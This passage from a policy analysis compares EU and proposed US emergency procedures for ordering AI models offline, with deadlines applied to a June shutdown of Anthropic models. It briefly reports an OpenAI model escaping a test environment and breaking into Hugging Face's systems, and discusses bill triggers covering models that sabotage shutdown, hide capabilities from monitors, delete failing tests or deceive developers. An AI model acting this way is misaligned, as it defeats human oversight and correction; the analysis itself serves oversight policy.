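Neither Italian order had to meet the GDPR's time limit for urgent measures. That limit applies when a regulator bypasses the usual cooperation with a company's lead authority, and neither OpenAI in March 2023 nor DeepSeek had a lead authority. A company without a European base can therefore face an urgent order with no end date from any EU country's regulator. OpenAI now has its European base in Ireland, so Italy's regulator would have to use the urgency procedure in Article 66 to stop ChatGPT again on privacy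 grounds.

Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national privacy regulator act immediately in its own country, for up to three months, if circumstances are exceptional and people's rights urgently need protection. The regulator must promptly send its reasons to the other regulators concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators (GDPR.eu, *Art. 66 GDPR Urgency procedure*).

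If the regulator wants a lasting measure, it can ask the board for an urgent opinion or a binding decision. The board decides by simple majority within two weeks, according to DATUREX's *Art. 66 GDPR Urgency procedure*. The national measure lapses if nobody acts.

The board does not always grant regulators' requests for urgent action. In May 2021, Hamburg's regulator barred Facebook for three months from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, and asked for a lasting measure across Europe. The board refused in July because Hamburg had not shown enough evidence of a violation or of urgency. In 2023 it agreed with Norway's regulator, which had temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertising at Norwegians based on their online behaviour. The board told the Irish regulator to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

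Regulators from other countries are a better check on an urgent order than the issuing regulator's own colleagues, because they took no part in it and have less to lose by rejecting it. They also understand the law and the technology better than most judges. But under this procedure the board reviews a national order only if a regulator asks, and a regulator satisfied with a three-month order has no reason to ask. Three months could be most of the time before a newer model replaces a chatbot.

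### When silence counts as approval

The AI Act uses the opposite default. Its Article 79 covers AI systems that pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 81 sets out what happens if another country objects to a national ban. The main steps are:

1. A national market surveillance authority evaluates the system and finds that it breaks the Act.
2. The authority tells the company to fix the system, withdraw it or recall it, within fifteen working days at most.
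3. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country. It notifies the Commission and the other countries, and passes on the company's arguments.
4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the Act treats the measure as justified, and the other countries must act against the system too.
5. If someone objects, the Commission consults both sides and decides within six months of the original notification. It can require the country to withdraw the measure, or require every country to follow it.

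For practices that the Act prohibits outright, objections are due within thirty days and the Commission's decision within sixty.

| Procedure | Reviewer | Deadline | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order by the Garante's president | The Garante's board | Its next meeting, within 30 days | The order is void from the start |
| GDPR, Article 66 | The European Data Protection Board, if a regulator asks | 2 weeks from the request | The measure lapses after 3 months at most |
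| AI Act, Article 79 | Other national authorities and the Commission | 3 months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice | The measure stands and spreads to other countries |
| AI Act, Article 81 | The Commission, after an objection | 6 months, or 60 days for a prohibited practice | The Act does not say, so the measure probably stands |

The default in Article 79 makes sense for ordinary products. A toy that is dangerous in one country is usually dangerous in others, and regulators would waste time if each had to approve every ban. A single objection is also enough to bring in the Commission, so a company needs to persuade only one authority to object.

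Authorities in other countries may stay silent only because they lack time. They have their own cases and gain little by spending weeks on a foreign measure against a company they do not know. A poorly supported ban could then spread across the EU without anyone outside the first authority having tested the evidence.

The company has a right to be heard by the authority itself. EU product rules, which the AI Act adopts, require the authority to give exact reasons for a measure and to allow the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In an urgent case, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The rules set no deadline in days for the hearing or the review, and a late review does not end the measure. New York's rules for horse trainers failed in *Barchi* partly because they lacked such a deadline.

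### What the Digital Omnibus changed

These AI Act procedures have applied since August 2, 2026, but there are fewer duties to enforce than lawmakers planned. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the law delays the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules by twelve months, to August 2, 2028. Until those dates, a national authority will find it harder to show that such a system breaks the Act.

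The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and a national measure under it can use the thirty-day track.

For the best-known chatbots, the more important change is who enforces the AI Act. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. ChatGPT and Claude fit that description. National authorities keep control in some cases, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. In general, though, the AI Office would issue any AI Act order against one of these services, and national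 regulators would not have three months to object to it. Privacy regulators keep their separate powers under the GDPR.

### The Commission's power to recall a model

The Commission also has powers over general-purpose models themselves, as opposed to the services built on them. The duties on their providers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act but did not move that date. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

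Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission would normally take other steps before making such a request. It can demand documents under Article 91. The AI Office can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

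Before requiring a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" that arises from an evaluation. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition of its own. It requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the harshest measure has one of the loosest conditions. Dialogue with the provider is also optional. EU law requires the Commission to choose the least restrictive measure that works, which would help a provider in court, but a statutory requirement to make a clear finding would help before the order takes effect.

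Providers have the same right to be heard as companies under Article 79, with ten working days to respond unless the case is too urgent. For an order like the one against Anthropic on June 12, the Commission would have had to wait until June 26. If it acted first, it would review its own decision afterwards, with no fixed deadline for the review and no expiry date for the order. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how readily it will use them.

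The provider could challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court within about two months. Suing does not suspend the decision, so the provider would also have to ask the court's president for interim relief. It would have to show that it has a serious legal argument, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that the balance of interests favours suspension. In a very urgent case, the president can briefly suspend a decision before the Commission has replied.

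Amazon's case suggests how EU courts might handle a challenge to such an order. In July 2023, Amazon challenged the Commission's decision to subject its shop to the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Less than three months later, the president of the court hearing the case suspended one of those duties, which was to publish a database of advertisements. The EU's highest court reversed the suspension in March 2024. It accepted that Amazon might suffer irreparable harm but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law.

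An AI provider could face the same answer if the Commission alleged a serious risk to the public. It would also struggle to show irreparable harm, because EU judges usually hold that lost revenue can be compensated later, unless the loss threatens the company's survival. A small company with one product could argue that its survival is at risk more easily than Google or OpenAI could. Customers would find it hardest to bring a case, since they generally cannot challenge a decision addressed to someone else unless it affects them directly and singles them out.

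## Proposed US emergency powers over AI models

The European Commission can already order an AI model off the market. The US Congress is still deciding whether to give a federal agency a comparable power. By early December 2026, members had put forward four main proposals, and Anthropic had drafted another. None is law, and although all would let the government stop a dangerous model, they differ greatly in who could correct a mistake and how soon.

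### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 returned. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two recent incidents as reasons for the bill. An OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law against Anthropic.

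The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only published open weights would probably fall outside these definitions, but the Secretary would have to update them every year and could take into account how companies release their weights.

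The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
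- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires any harm. The fourth is very broad, since a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The Secretary must find that an incident happened, but need not find that the danger continues or that another incident is likely.

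The bill's trigger would probably not cover the June case that helped inspire it. The public record describes no deaths, no large losses and no model acting on its own, and Amazon's researchers may have been doing the kind of structured testing that the bill excludes. The OpenAI incident fits better, but it also began in a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion ended when the model got out.

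The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in the part about the shutdown tools that companies must maintain, not in its emergency clause. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the emergency clause does not give the government that power.

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order. An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could suspend a single account or pattern of use, cut off all users, or shut the system down. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing.

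The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model did, so a reviewer could test the model later. It would also have to tell users about the order where practicable, whereas Legion LegalTech learned of the June shutdown when its software stopped working.

### A fast answer from the same official

The bill's review provisions are weak despite their short deadlines. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the answer is due five days later. Pilots whose licences the FAA suspends in an emergency have the same deadlines, but their challenges go to a separate agency, while the company's petition goes to the Secretary, acting through the same CISA director. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary does not answer in time, the petition counts as refused.

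The usual reason for treating silence as a refusal is to let a company go to court instead of waiting forever for a reply. That reason has little force here, because the bill does not require the company to petition the Secretary before suing. The department therefore loses nothing if it misses the five-day deadline.

The company would have sixty days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but that deadline would not apply to the court's ruling. Anthropic had the same sixty days to file in the same court when it challenged one of the Pentagon's supply-chain designations. The court ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed, and the designation stayed in force throughout.

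An order would also have no expiry date, so the Secretary would never have to renew it or make a new finding. The Energy Department's power over coal plants, under which officials have renewed orders every ninety days, is stricter on this point. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons, so a company might have to write its petition over a weekend without knowing why the order was issued.

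The bill would still make an important improvement on the June order by letting a court ask whether the evidence reasonably supported the decision. Unlike the export law, the bill does not exempt these orders from the Administrative Procedure Act.

### The FRONTIER Act

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has much more detailed limits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which keeps a power to block dangerous models. The clauses below are from the July version and may differ in the revision.

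An "imminent catastrophic risk" would trigger the powers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing help not otherwise publicly available with certain weapons, including cyberweapons; committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; or evading control. The words "not otherwise publicly available" would have made Anthropic's main argument about the June jailbreak, that other models could do the same, central to the case.

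The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is broader than it seems. It requires only that the risk be "present or impending", not the harm, so it arguably covers a model that might contribute to a disaster next year.

The Commerce Secretary would decide, and could use two kinds of order, set out in U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Provisional order | Final order |
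|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | A written finding, with facts and reasons |
| Earlier steps | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time | A provisional order in force, and a hearing if the company asked for one |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days |
| Repetition | Only if the facts are materially different | Any number of 90-day renewals, each with a new finding |
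| Court review | None, except for some constitutional claims | A federal district court in Washington |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |

A company would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within thirty days of the request. The Secretary would carry the burden of proof and would have to show the company all the information behind the order. The Secretary could choose an officer to preside over the hearing.

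If the Secretary missed the thirty-day deadline, no final order could follow, and the provisional order would lapse on day 45. Delay would therefore hurt the government, as it does under FISA, though 45 days is much longer than FISA's seven. Every order would also have to state what would end it and describe any possible repair. Under such a rule, the White House would have needed a dated notice to Anthropic, or a written reason for not sending one. It could not have relied on an anonymous official's claim, reported by Politico, that it had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

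### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act's limits

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so an order that the Secretary withdrew on day 18, like the one in June, would never become reviewable. The ban on repeated provisional orders, which resembles the Supreme Court's rule in *Sloan*, would be hard to enforce because a company that received a second order on the same facts could complain only to the Secretary.

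The exception for constitutional claims seems to cover challenges to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority under it. It may not cover a claim that officials used a valid law to punish a company for its speech, which is one of the claims Anthropic won in California. A judge might hear such a claim anyway, because courts usually require very clear wording before they find that a law bars constitutional claims. A legislature worried about pretext should still say in the law that courts can hear these claims.

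Final orders have a different weakness, because the Secretary alone could renew them for as long as the risk allegedly continued. The bill would require a new written finding each time and let the company challenge each renewal in court, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. That is better than the Kill Switch Act's open-ended order, but courts could still fall behind the renewals, as they did in the Campbell case.

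The bill's most ambitious clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The clause probably wouldn't prevent another order like the one in June, because it applies only when officials cite such a risk, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter did not say what the danger was. Officials could avoid the new limits by alleging a smaller danger and relying on export law as before. They would then face stricter limits in the gravest cases than in weaker ones.

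A clause could fix this by making the new procedure the only way to order a model offline for any reason related to its capabilities. That clause would be harder to pass because it would take away powers that the Commerce and Defense departments already claim.

### Blocking a model before its release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. After-the-fact review would matter less, since the government does not need an emergency order to stop a model it has never approved. Delays would instead hurt the developer, who could not release the model while officials considered it. A quick way to challenge a refusal would therefore matter as much as the deadlines for reviewing a shutdown do in the other bills. Licensing also doesn't address dangers discovered after approval, such as a new jailbreak.

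The SAFE AI Act is the least settled of the congressional proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement included a promise of due process but no appeal procedure, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text. By early December there was a discussion draft, so the review provisions could still change considerably.

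Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before use. But most of its measures would start only after eighteen months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For more than a year, the Secretary might have the power to stop models without the testing system that is supposed to show which ones are dangerous. There is a good reason to start the emergency power first, since a threat could arise within those eighteen months, but the gap makes an early, independent check on that power more important.

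Unlike the Kill Switch Act, Anthropic's draft bill would require a court's approval before the government could block a model. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

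Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the earlier formula, the judge would be told to count C but not this harm, H. The objection is a little overstated, because the department's whole petition would be about H. But if the law mentions only C, a judge may well give C more weight, and adding H would take one sentence.

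Delay is a more serious problem. Judges issued restraining orders within a day in the Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases because they could act on limited evidence and hold a hearing later. If the department had to make its detailed case before a judge could act, a real threat could continue for weeks. Anthropic has an interest in making itself hard to shut down. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

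### Two plans from outside Congress

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes three limits on an order to suspend public access to a model. The executive branch would first have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours. The order would expire after thirty days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

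The written finding would be the most useful of these, because it would commit the government to its reasons from the first day. The same article suggests that the Commerce Department's export bureau act only on a written finding by CAISI. CAISI would then have a role like that of the FDA's health hazard committee.

The trigger is too strict. In June, researchers had demonstrated a jailbreak, but there was no public evidence that anyone had used it to do broad harm. If the next jailbreak lets users design a pathogen, officials would have to wait for somebody to get hurt before acting. "Ongoing" should probably be "ongoing or likely within days".

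Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants a new agency with independent leaders and protected funding. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a three-stage procedure for an acute threat. The agency would have 72 hours to review the claim, could then issue a temporary order, and would have to complete a written determination within thirty days, after independent validation. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and the government would carry the burden of proof throughout.

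The remedy would depend on the finding:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on its use, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

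This would not have settled the June dispute by itself, but it would have turned an argument about whether Anthropic was cooperating into a question engineers could test. Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak, which belongs in the first row, while David Sacks described something closer to the last row.

Maldonado suggests a similar first step, borrowed from software security. The government would tell the company about the jailbreak in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it, and officials would go further only if the fix failed. She also proposes a standard scale for rating jailbreaks, so that regulators and developers mean the same thing by "severe". Without one, an official could choose a remedy first and then pick the severity rating that allows it.

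### Review before or after the order

Rasser's plan seems to leave the model running during the 72-hour review. Whether that is wise depends on the alternative. In the earlier invented example, an order gains $50 million a day against a real threat and loses $10 million a day against a false one. Suppose that an order without review lasts 18 days, a real threat would last just as long, and a 72-hour review is always right.

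| Choice | If the threat is real | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Order at once, no review for 18 days | Gains 900 million | Loses 180 million |
| Review for 3 days, then order if justified | Gains 750 million | Loses nothing |
| Order at once, review within 3 days | Gains 900 million | Loses 30 million |

Waiting for a 72-hour review before issuing an order is better than issuing one without review, unless the chance of a real threat is above 180/330, or about 55%. But issuing the order immediately and reviewing it within 72 hours is better than waiting if that chance is above 30/180, or about 17%. So the review is worth having whether it comes before or after the order, and for a reasonably credible threat it should take place while the order is in force.

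The first order can also be mild. The filter in the earlier example prevents $54 million of harm a day and costs $2 million, so using it immediately is worthwhile if the threat is more than about 4% likely. A sensible version of Rasser's plan would allow a temporary filter in the first hour and require the 72-hour review before a full shutdown, except for threats that no filter can stop.

### June 12 to July 1 under each clock

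The table applies the proposals that set definite deadlines to the June events. This assumes that the government could have met each proposal's trigger, which is doubtful for the Kill Switch Act and the Atlantic Council's plan. The FRONTIER entries are for a provisional order under the July version.

| Day | Date | What happened | What each proposal would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | June 12 | Lutnick's letter arrives and Anthropic switches off both models | Atlantic Council: a written finding before the order. FRONTIER Act: notice, or a written reason for skipping it. Rasser: the 72-hour review starts |
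| 2 | June 14 | | Kill Switch Act: last chance to petition. Atlantic Council: committees have the finding |
| 3 | June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials | FRONTIER Act: committees have the order. Rasser: the review ends and a temporary order can begin |
| 7 | June 19 | Talks continue | Kill Switch Act: latest date for an answer, with silence counting as refusal |
| 10 | June 22 | Talks continue | FRONTIER Act: last day to request a hearing |
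| 14 | June 26 | Approved organisations regain Mythos 5 | FRONTIER Act: answer due if Anthropic asked on June 12 for the order to be lifted |
| 18 | June 30 | The government withdraws the order | |
| 19 | July 1 | Fable 5 returns | |
| 30 | July 12 | | Atlantic Council: the order expires unless renewed. Rasser: written determination due, counting from June 12. FRONTIER Act: hearing decision due if Anthropic asked on June 12 |
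| 45 | July 27 | | FRONTIER Act: the provisional order lapses |
| 60 | August 11 | | Kill Switch Act: last day to go to court, with the order still in force |

None of the expiry dates would have ended the order before the government did. The Atlantic Council article argues that a thirty-day limit would have kept the order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip". The order would have had an end date, but Anthropic would still have had to bargain. On June 30, most companies in its position would have accepted the government's terms to restore Fable 5 the next day, rather than hold out for at least twelve more days and hope that officials had found no new evidence.

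An expiry date pressures officials only if it falls before they would otherwise get what they want. In June, a seven-day limit like FISA's would have been short enough to do that.

Before June 30, each act would have guaranteed Anthropic one answer, by June 19 under the Kill Switch Act and by June 26 under the FRONTIER Act, if it had asked at the first or last opportunity shown in the table. Both answers would have come from the official who issued the order. The FRONTIER Act's hearing has better rules on evidence and the burden of proof, but it could have come as late as July 22, three weeks after Fable 5 was back. Congress could have required a hearing within days for models already offline and kept the longer deadline for harder cases.

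The FRONTIER Act also poses a risk to a company that would rather negotiate than request a hearing. If Anthropic had let the ten days pass without requesting one, the Secretary could have issued a final order on June 23, lasting until September 21, although that order could at least have been challenged in court. Legion would have had no right to a hearing under any of these plans, since only the developer can request one under the two bills.

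Rasser's plan is the strongest on this timeline because it would have required someone outside the Commerce Secretary's control to judge the jailbreak by the evening of June 15. But it depends on an agency that does not exist, and that agency might not be able to make the judgment in three days.

### How much discretion officials need

The best argument for a broad power is that legislators cannot list dangers they have not thought of, and a model released next year may be dangerous in a way that no current bill describes. The Kill Switch Act is good evidence for this. Its sponsors wrote it within weeks of the June shutdown, with that case in mind, but its trigger probably doesn't cover that shutdown.

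Legislators can define the trigger by how severe and imminent the harm is, rather than by listing the ways a model might cause it. But a single high threshold can exclude serious harms that fall below it. A blog post about the FRONTIER Act, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on the threshold for catastrophic risk. A model that helped criminals steal $20 million from each of a hundred hospitals might never meet it, because no single incident would reach $1 billion. Matching the remedy to the danger would address much of this problem. An official could require a filter based on modest evidence of moderate harm, but would need much stronger evidence of much worse harm to shut a model down.

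The need to protect secret evidence is another reason to give officials discretion. The government may know from an intercepted message that a foreign group is using a model, and revealing this could expose the source. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress, but its hearing clause entitles the company to "all information" behind the order, with no exception for classified material. An official might therefore leave the best evidence out of the case or refuse to comply with the clause. Letting advisers with security clearances examine the material on the company's behalf would reduce this problem.

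There is also less need for secrecy than it might seem, because the main evidence about a jailbreak is usually a prompt and the model's answer, and the provider has to see both to block the technique. Even when evidence must stay secret, the government can publish the criteria it applies. The Atlantic Council article expressed hope that the administration would do so in its August framework. As of mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

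Wide discretion can also reduce the evidence that officials rely on. Companies tell CAISI about their models voluntarily, and both Maldonado and the Atlantic Council article warn that they will share less if disclosure can lead to a shutdown. A mandatory reporting rule would reduce the problem because companies could no longer protect themselves by staying quiet, but it would not stop them from searching less thoroughly for flaws they would have to report.

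The shortage of evaluators is the hardest objection to answer. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. If an order lapses whenever testers are late, a justified order could lapse because a small team was handling two emergencies at once. Developers spend months testing their own models, so a 72-hour deadline can look designed to make the government fail.

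Rasser replies that an emergency review only has to check one claim, such as whether a particular jailbreak works and what it adds, rather than evaluate the whole model. Testers would check that claim against results they already have from testing the model before release. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic made a similar comparison within weeks of the June order, though nobody has said how long the tests took.

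The reply works for a known model and a specific jailbreak. It works less well for a model that has deceived its developer, or for a biological risk that testers can't safely test directly. In those cases, a judge could allow one short extension if the government showed that testing was under way. More staff would help in all of these cases. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.
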